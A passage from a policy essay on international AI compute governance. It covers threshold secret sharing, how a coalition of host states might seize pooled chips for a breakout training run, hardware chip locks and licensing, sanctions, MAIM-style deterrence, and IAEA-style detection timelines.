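Voting closed on 16 November, and two trustees supplied their parts of the key, but the third had permanently lost his. Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, quotes the association as calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association declared the election void and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voters. From then on, only two of the three parts would be needed.

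heise online's *WTF* observes that the association had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. Reducing the requirement to two reverses that judgement, as a reader pointed out beneath Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Two trustees can now do what the old rule existed to prevent. Another reader proposed five trustees, any three of whom could decrypt the votes.

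A small calculation supports the second reader. Suppose, using invented figures, that each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing the key and a 2 per cent chance of being willing to collude, all independently.

| Scheme | Lost keys it survives | Chance that nobody can count the votes | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
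| 3-of-5 | 2 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes a lost election about 50 times less likely and collusion about 150 times more likely. Adding two trustees makes both less likely than under 2-of-3, as long as the new trustees are independent and competent, but such people are hard to find. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) wrote 17 months before the failure that human trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly.

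With a fixed number of holders, making a k-of-n scheme safer against collusion makes it less tolerant of lost shares. To withstand t colluders and still work after losing l shares, it needs more than t + l holders. With 12 hosts, a key that requires seven of them is safe against six colluders and survives the loss of five shares. Raising the threshold to nine would protect against eight colluders, but the key would then survive the loss of only three shares.

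If a war destroys one host's data centre, the chips elsewhere keep working, so a pool of chips cannot lock everyone out the way the election did. Safety reduces capacity instead, since guarding against two blocs rather than one halves the largest safe pool. The danger of a lock-out would return if the agreement also put a shared key on the chips themselves.

### Partial shares of a secret and of a pool

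In a secure k-of-n scheme, a group one share short of the threshold learns nothing about the key. LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* calls such schemes "all or nothing" and contrasts them with insecure ones, which leak a little with every share. Compute resembles the insecure kind because every chip adds some capability. Three holders of a 4-of-12 key can do nothing with it, but three of the example's hosts could match Grok 4's training run in 39 days, compared with 29 days for four hosts. A 30-day deadline would create something like a threshold of four, but even then three hosts could complete about three-quarters of the training computation in 29 days and get a somewhat weaker model.

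Ramp schemes, which George Blakley and Catherine Meadows described in 1984, resemble dispersed chips more closely than k-of-n schemes do. A group with fewer shares than a lower limit learns nothing, a group with more than an upper limit learns the whole secret, and between the limits each extra share reveals part of it.

The line 5 + 3x becomes a simple ramp scheme if the slope is also part of the secret. The dealer now protects two numbers, 5 and 3, and there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs. Holder 1, whose share is 8, knows that the two numbers add up to 8 modulo 11, which leaves only 11 pairs. One share therefore reveals half of the information, and a second reveals the rest. In exchange, shares of the same size protect twice as much data.

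If the dealer uses the parabola 5 + 3x + cx² and chooses c at random, one share reveals nothing about the secret, two reveal half of it and three reveal all of it. Chips resemble the steeper version, in which even one share reveals something, because one host's 50,000 chips already have plenty of uses.

This last point changes how a conspiracy would form. The holder of a key share gains nothing until it has found k − 1 partners, and anyone it approaches could report it. A host acting alone can run 6,250 copies of an existing model or pass the MIRI draft's training limit within six hours. It could seize its chips first and invite partners afterwards, when the agreement was already in trouble and joining looked less risky. The number of hosts that must collude is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to begin.

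Chips are in some ways safer to spread than key shares. A thief can copy a key share without leaving a trace, but stealing 50,000 H100s means moving about 800 tonnes of servers and leaving empty racks. A secret is also permanently exposed as soon as enough holders combine their shares, and the Ronin thieves needed only two transactions to empty the bridge. A coalition that seized enough chips would still need weeks to train its model, and other governments could intervene in that time.

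### Replacing shares

Shareholders change jobs, lose their shares or fall under suspicion, so key schemes need a way to replace shares. Shamir's method does this by drawing a new curve through the same secret. In the small example, the dealer might replace 5 + 3x with 5 + 7x, which gives the three holders 1, 8 and 4 instead of 8, 0 and 3. A thief who stole holder 1's old share, 8, and later steals holder 2's new one, also 8, will fit a flat line through them and wrongly conclude that the secret is 8. Stolen shares are useful together only if they come from the same issue, so replacing shares often protects against a thief who collects them slowly.

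The dealer can also add a holder without changing anyone else's share, as long as k stays the same. IANA routinely makes similar changes. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) describes a plan to replace two of the seven recovery holders and reissue the group's credentials at a ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia. Since 2010, 17 of the 21 seats have changed holders without any facility having to move.

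Old shares still work together after they are replaced. If holders 1 and 2 both keep their old shares, 8 and 0, they can recover the secret, 5. Shamir notes that a share is gone only when its holder can no longer access it. An owner who doubts that enough old shares are gone has to change the secret itself, which for a signing key means persuading everyone who relies on it to accept a new one.

When one of the example's lone hosts allied with the bloc of two, restoring the balance meant moving 90,000 chips. A key dealer could respond to the same alliance by issuing new shares and counting the three hosts as one, but chips have no equivalent. The drafters of a chip treaty therefore have to predict alliances years ahead, because they can't correct mistakes at the next meeting as they could with keys.

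The threshold of a key scheme also stays fixed. Shamir's proof counts possibilities and doesn't assume that any calculation is too hard, so faster computers or better methods cannot recover the key from three shares when four are required. Many other cryptographic tools lack this protection. Sen, in *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, reports an American government warning that findings by AI companies affect the security of some systems now in use. Better algorithms can also lower B. If B fell to a third of its value each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the example's pool would stop being 4-of-12 after about three months, when B reached 150,000 and three hosts were enough. It would be 2-of-12 within eight months, and after about 15 months any one host could break out alone.

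## What could stop a coalition that holds enough chips?

In the 12-host example, a coalition that holds the breakout quantity B, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, still needs about 29 days of training to match Grok 4. Before the run, its members must secretly agree on a plan and be able to use the chips. During the run, every government outside the coalition has a reason to interfere.

### Keeping the plan secret

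Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 officials in each host state have to know about a planned seizure, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it. The plan then has a 67 per cent chance of staying secret with two hosts, 45 per cent with four and 24 per cent with seven.

A treaty can encourage leaks. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would protect whistleblowers and four would use interviews or human intelligence. The drafters mainly want these measures to find hidden data centres, but whistleblower protections could also let an official safely report a plot.

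The freeze of Russia's reserves in 2022 is a reason not to rely on leaks to stop a coalition. The allies planned it for months, but Russia reacted only on the last weekend, and a warning helps only if someone believes it in time.

### Dividing the gains

The partners must also settle who runs the project and who keeps the model. The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that when the winners' gains come from the losers, a coalition will grow just large enough to win. Any further member would claim a share without adding anything the others need. Riker called this a minimal winning coalition, which in the example would be four hosts with 50,000 chips each.

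Such a coalition is fragile, because every member knows the others need it. If one of the four left after ten days, the other three would finish on day 35 instead of day 29. With a fifth host, the coalition would finish on day 23, and it could lose a member and still have four. Nobody knows B precisely, and Riker accepted that players who are unsure how much they need will recruit more than the minimum.

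Riker's argument also assumes that the prize shrinks as more people share it. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so five partners could each keep the whole model. But a military or economic lead over everyone else shrinks with each government that shares it. The argument therefore applies better to a coalition seeking dominance than to one whose members each just want a powerful model.

Distributed training makes it easier for coalition members to strike a deal, because every site holds a full copy of the model throughout. A run the length of DeepSeek-V3's, with sites exchanging updates every 500 steps, would involve about 470 exchanges. If a partner withheld its last update, the others would lose very little. If the coalition instead moved all its chips to one country, the other members would have to trust that country to hand over the trained model, and no court would enforce the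 deal.

The treaty could exploit this mistrust by promising immunity, and perhaps the other plotters' hosting rights, to the first host that reports a planned seizure. Many competition authorities similarly waive the fine for the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel. If a coalition needs every member, one confession might be enough to stop it.

### When would a group want to break the agreement?

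A coalition with enough chips for a breakout may still not want to attempt one. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), by Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern, gives a test for this. An arrangement is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and k-resilient if no member of any group of up to k players can gain even when the whole group changes its behaviour together. The paper also allows for some players with unexpected preferences, such as a government that would wreck the agreement however much it harmed itself.

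A payoff model by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, gives a rough idea of when a member would gain. It has two great powers, and it sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A power gains by defecting if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning > 1

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a defector needs at least a 74 per cent chance of winning when winning is worth 1.5, and at least 56 per cent when it is worth 2. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would keep the first defector's chances close to 50 per cent, because the other side would start racing too. They accept that the model is simple and sensitive to the value of winning.

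If four equal partners split the extra 0.5 that winning brings, each values success at 1.125 and needs to be about 99 per cent sure of it. A patron that keeps the whole gain needs to be only 74 per cent sure. The split is an added assumption, but it shows why coalitions of equals are harder to form.

An arrangement fails the k-resilience test if even one member of a colluding group would gain, because that member might control the others or pay them to join in. In the example, the patron of the bloc of five could give orders to settle every dispute about who hosts the run and who keeps the model. It could also wait until the day of the seizure to tell the hosts, so that far fewer people could leak the plan. The remaining obstacle would be a host's refusal to obey, as in Turkey in 2003. Mistrust is therefore useful protection against a group of unaligned hosts, but a designer should not count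 on it inside a bloc.

### Chips that need permission to work

Hardware locks, which keep a chip from working without a current authorisation, could stop even a united bloc. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, describes a design with thousands of tiny security circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser. The authoriser uses a secret key to produce a licence valid only for that number. A circuit without a recent licence disables the part of the chip it guards, and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

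The default is off because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet or in an unknown place. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari also describes a milder scheme, from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Under that scheme, 200,000 seized chips would do the work of 2,000 and take nearly eight years to match Grok 4's training run.

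If several states share the authoriser's key under a k-of-n scheme, a coalition needs enough signatures as well as enough chips. Suppose each of the five blocs in the example holds 120,000 chips and one key share, and any three shares can issue a licence. Two blocs have enough chips for a breakout, but they need a third bloc's signature to run them. If the lock can't be bypassed, the threshold rises from two blocs to three. Better algorithms would reduce B but not the number of signatures required, so the threshold would stay at three.

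The signatories do not have to be host states. Governments that host none of the pooled chips would have nothing to seize, although a patron could still pressure them.

A licence must expire well before a breakout could finish. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update to the rules on a chip might last three months, or one month for early versions. If a licence only switched the chip on for three months, a coalition that seized its chips the day after renewal could finish a 29-day run about two months before the licence expired. Even a one-month licence would be long enough. With weekly licences, the coalition would complete about a quarter of the run before the chips stopped. The proposed updates would also carry rules about which computations the chip may perform, which might block forbidden training even while an update was valid. But Aarne and Petrie think rules that a chip can check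 entirely by itself may not be feasible, at least for some time.

### How ready are the locks?

Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated each on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Off-switches built into the chip were in the third category and still need research and development. Requiring several parties to approve a training run was in the fourth. This mechanism has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories or what happens when one of them does not respond.

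Ansari cites a published estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering built into chips, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. Locks would probably take about as long. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's survey appeared, the new chips would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. If algorithms improve threefold each year, B would be under 500 chips by the earlier date. By the time locks designed to protect a pool of large data centres were widespread, a few racks would long have been enough, unless a research ban had slowed progress.

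Some parts of a safeguard built into the chips already exist. Ansari notes that the H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, checks its firmware for a valid signature and can report its state to a remote party. Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers' data, and making them resist a government is much harder.

Recent policy has focused on tracking chips. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips and covers more than 100,000 data centre chips so far. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips. In March 2026 the industry's main trade group called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia staff privately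 told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, though Congress had not yet passed it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

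Location checks would help against smuggling and against a coalition that moved its chips. They would do little against a host that seized a data centre and left the chips in place, because every chip would still report the correct location.

### A state with time and possession

A state that physically controls the chips may defeat a lock if it has enough time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to attackers "up to and including state-level actors" among the open problems. Ansari argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering rather than complete protection, as in nuclear inspections. That standard is sensible when a government wants to cheat and still look compliant, but a coalition that has openly seized its chips has no reason to hide its tampering.

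A lock that eventually fails can still be valuable because it delays the coalition. Suppose other governments can reliably stop a run 60 days after a seizure. The table gives the number of chips a coalition would need to match Grok 4's run in the time left after the lock fails. The delays are invented.

| Days the lock holds | Training days left | Chips needed | Hosts needed, at 50,000 chips each |
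|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 96,000 | 2 |
| 20 | 40 | 145,000 | 3 |
| 40 | 20 | 289,000 | 6 |
| 50 | 10 | 579,000 | 12 |

The delay that matters is how long the lock holds after the seizure. A coalition could study the lock beforehand on chips it owned legally, and a flaw in one chip may exist in every chip of the same design. A designer who assumes the lock will hold for 40 days should have evidence that such preparation could not shorten that time.

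### A coalition that switches off other states' chips

If chips stop without a fresh licence, a group that can block licences can use the same lock to disable everyone else's computing. When k of n signatories must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can do this by refusing. The options for the five blocs are:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Blocs needed to license seized chips | Blocs needed to block all licences |
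|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so a rule that makes a breakout harder also makes a blockade easier. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of a set of major states could be enough, so that nobody could switch off a rival without the agreement of all the others. This rule, shown in the first row, lets a signatory that breaks out license its own chips. A three-of-five rule balances the two dangers, but it removes the veto that a major power would probably insist on.

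In the worst case Aarne and Petrie analyse, a signatory secretly finds a way around the lock on its own chips, then refuses to sign for anyone else. In the example, a bloc with a veto could keep its 120,000 chips running while the other 480,000 stopped working. The others could eventually disable their own locks too, but the bloc would have a head start.

One remedy is to let a smaller group extend the current licence whenever the signatories can't agree on a new one. Aarne and Petrie point out that a few signatories could then approve stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. Chips could report which rules they are running, but a government might claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit. They also consider a fallback mode, in which a chip whose licence has expired can still do small computations and run approved models. A blockade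 would then stop research without shutting down hospitals and banks. They expect this mode to be very difficult to build into early versions.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would refuse to give a foreign authority that much leverage over them. Requiring several independent states to agree before anyone could disable a chip might overcome this objection, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Forethought's kill switches, which each founding government could use, face the same problem.

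### Cutting off supplies

If the lock fails or does not exist, outsiders have to stop the run by other means. The mildest option is to refuse the coalition new chips. If chips last four years, a coalition with 200,000 would lose roughly 4,000 to wear in a month, which would barely slow a 29-day run. An embargo might still deter a government that doubts a single run would bring it lasting power.

An embargo also works only if the suppliers are outside the coalition. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the leading companies are mostly in countries allied with the United States. Their governments could cut off most other coalitions, but nobody else could cut off the United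 States and its partners if they broke the agreement.

Financial sanctions can be just as quick to impose, but they rarely change a government's course within a month. Russia continued its war in Ukraine after Western governments froze much of its central bank's reserves in 2022. The threat of sanctions would still matter while a host was deciding whether to join.

### Sabotage and strikes

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks up to strikes on its data centres, and that no state should try because each can expect this response.

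Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND (2025) object that the nuclear comparison is weak because states practicing nuclear deterrence threaten to retaliate for an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may not be able to see how close a project is to success, so they could strike too late or over a false alarm.

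Inspecting the pooled chips would answer much of Arnold's objection, because everyone would know where the data centres were and how many chips each one held. Police driving inspectors off a site would be a clear sign of a seizure. But the RAND objection would still apply, and more host states would strengthen it. Stopping a coalition of four would mean attacking four countries, perhaps ones protected by a nuclear-armed patron, so governments that had sincerely promised to strike might hesitate to do it.

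Partial strikes would also achieve less against dispersed sites. If outsiders destroyed one of the four data centres on day 10, the other three would finish on day 35. Destroying two would delay the finish to day 48, and destroying three to day 86. These figures assume that the surviving sites can continue the run from their own copies of the model, as distributed training allows. So although dispersal forces a coalition to recruit several hosts, it also protects the training run once they have joined.

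### The strikes in the Gulf

The attacks of March 2026 show that a state can put large data centres out of action from the air. Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The company expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage. It reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

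Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain took three sites offline, and customers across the region lost banking, payment and delivery services. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these are widely believed to be the first deliberate attacks on data centres from the air. An Iranian news agency said Iran chose the Bahrain site to learn how such centres support its enemies' military. Amazon would not comment on that claim.

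An attacker could disable a site without destroying its chips. Cooling units and generators usually stand outside, and Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie analyst who has studied the risk of seizure in the Gulf, told the *Financial Times* that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. A coalition could then use the surviving chips only if it repaired the cooling or moved them to a hall where cooling works.

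The strikes are much weaker evidence that governments would use force to uphold a treaty, because Iran was already at war and the sites belonged to a company from an enemy country. Ordinary commercial data centres have fences and cameras but no air defences. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, suggested that data centres in the Gulf might now need missile defences. A coalition planning a breakout could install them too, and a patron with troops in the host country might already have them there.

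Winter-Levy expects more attacks of this kind, in the Gulf and elsewhere. Even if a host kept its promises, a strike on a monitored site would harm the hospitals, banks and businesses that used it for permitted work. If members threatened to bomb data centres covered by their own agreement, they would need a rule about who could order a strike. Otherwise, a nervous member might strike first over a disputed inspection. Aarne and Petrie describe a "less explosive" variant of MAIM in which parties could disable one another's chips by withholding licences, but it depends on chip locks that do not exist yet.

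### Can outsiders act in time?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to answer a similar question in checking that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear sites to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines conversion time as how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, and detection time as the longest that a diversion should go unnoticed. The agency's principle is that the two should be roughly equal.

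The estimates of conversion time, whose conditions *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces, assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process on substitute materials, and has the rest of the bomb ready. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and three months to a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's detection goals range from one month for unused material suitable for a bomb to one year for material that needs further enrichment.

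An agreement on chips could copy this method. It would assume that a coalition has skilled staff, working links between sites and a tested training recipe. Conversion time would then be the length of the training run, about 29 days for four of the example's hosts and 116 days for one. The IAEA's shortest detection goal, one month, would be slightly too long for chips, since four hosts could finish about a day before the deadline. That goal is already too long for some nuclear material, because a prepared state could convert bomb-grade metal well within a month.

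Detection is only part of the time that outsiders need. For a coalition to fail,

detection + decision + action < time the lock holds + training time

An open seizure would leave outsiders about four weeks for the other steps. A remote takeover that stayed hidden for six days, as the Ronin theft did, would leave them 23 days. The lock would not help during those six days, because unsuspecting signatories would keep renewing the licences. The MIRI draft requires states to update their registers every 90 days, which would be far too slow alone, so the draft depends on its permanent inspectors and cameras.

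Deciding how to respond could take longest. Unless governments had prepared as they did before freezing Russia's reserves, they would have to agree on the facts, the penalty and who would carry it out while the training continued. An agreement could save time by settling these points in advance. Some penalties could take effect automatically when inspectors lost access to a site, and the signatories could stop renewing licences without holding a vote.

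The IAEA principle also allows longer detection times in states where inspectors have found no undeclared material. A chip agreement could likewise allow longer detection times for hosts once inspectors had fully checked their declared chips. In the example, 50,000 hidden chips would cut the time one host needs for Grok 4's run from 116 days to 58. Better algorithms shorten both times, so the agreement would have to revise its deadlines whenever it revised B.

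### Is complete shutdown a reliable last resort?

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that complete shutdown stays reliable as a last resort. This assumes that inspectors still have physical access and that someone at the site will carry out the order. Neither assumption holds after a seizure, because the host's police would control the site and its staff.

Outsiders might still cut the electricity from a distance, but the host government could keep the data centre running by rationing power to everyone else. It could also have generators and fuel ready for the 50 megawatts its share needs, as xAI did on a larger scale.

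The MIRI draft requires chips to be switched off when inspectors cannot verify their use. Doing this before a seizure would offer limited protection, because a government that took over the building could turn the chips back on. Only removing or destroying them would put them beyond the host's reach.

The claim is more convincing for the case Koopmanschap and Barten had in mind, where a government still accepts the agreement and someone at one of its sites is breaking the rules. The operator could then shut the site down within minutes.

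Outsiders without access to the site could shut down the chips only if the chips could stop by themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten find kill switches in four of the eight proposals they compare and offline licensing in three. By Ansari's ratings, both still need years of development. Until they are ready, outsiders facing a coalition that already held enough chips would have to rely on whatever supply cuts, sanctions and strikes they were willing to use within about a month.
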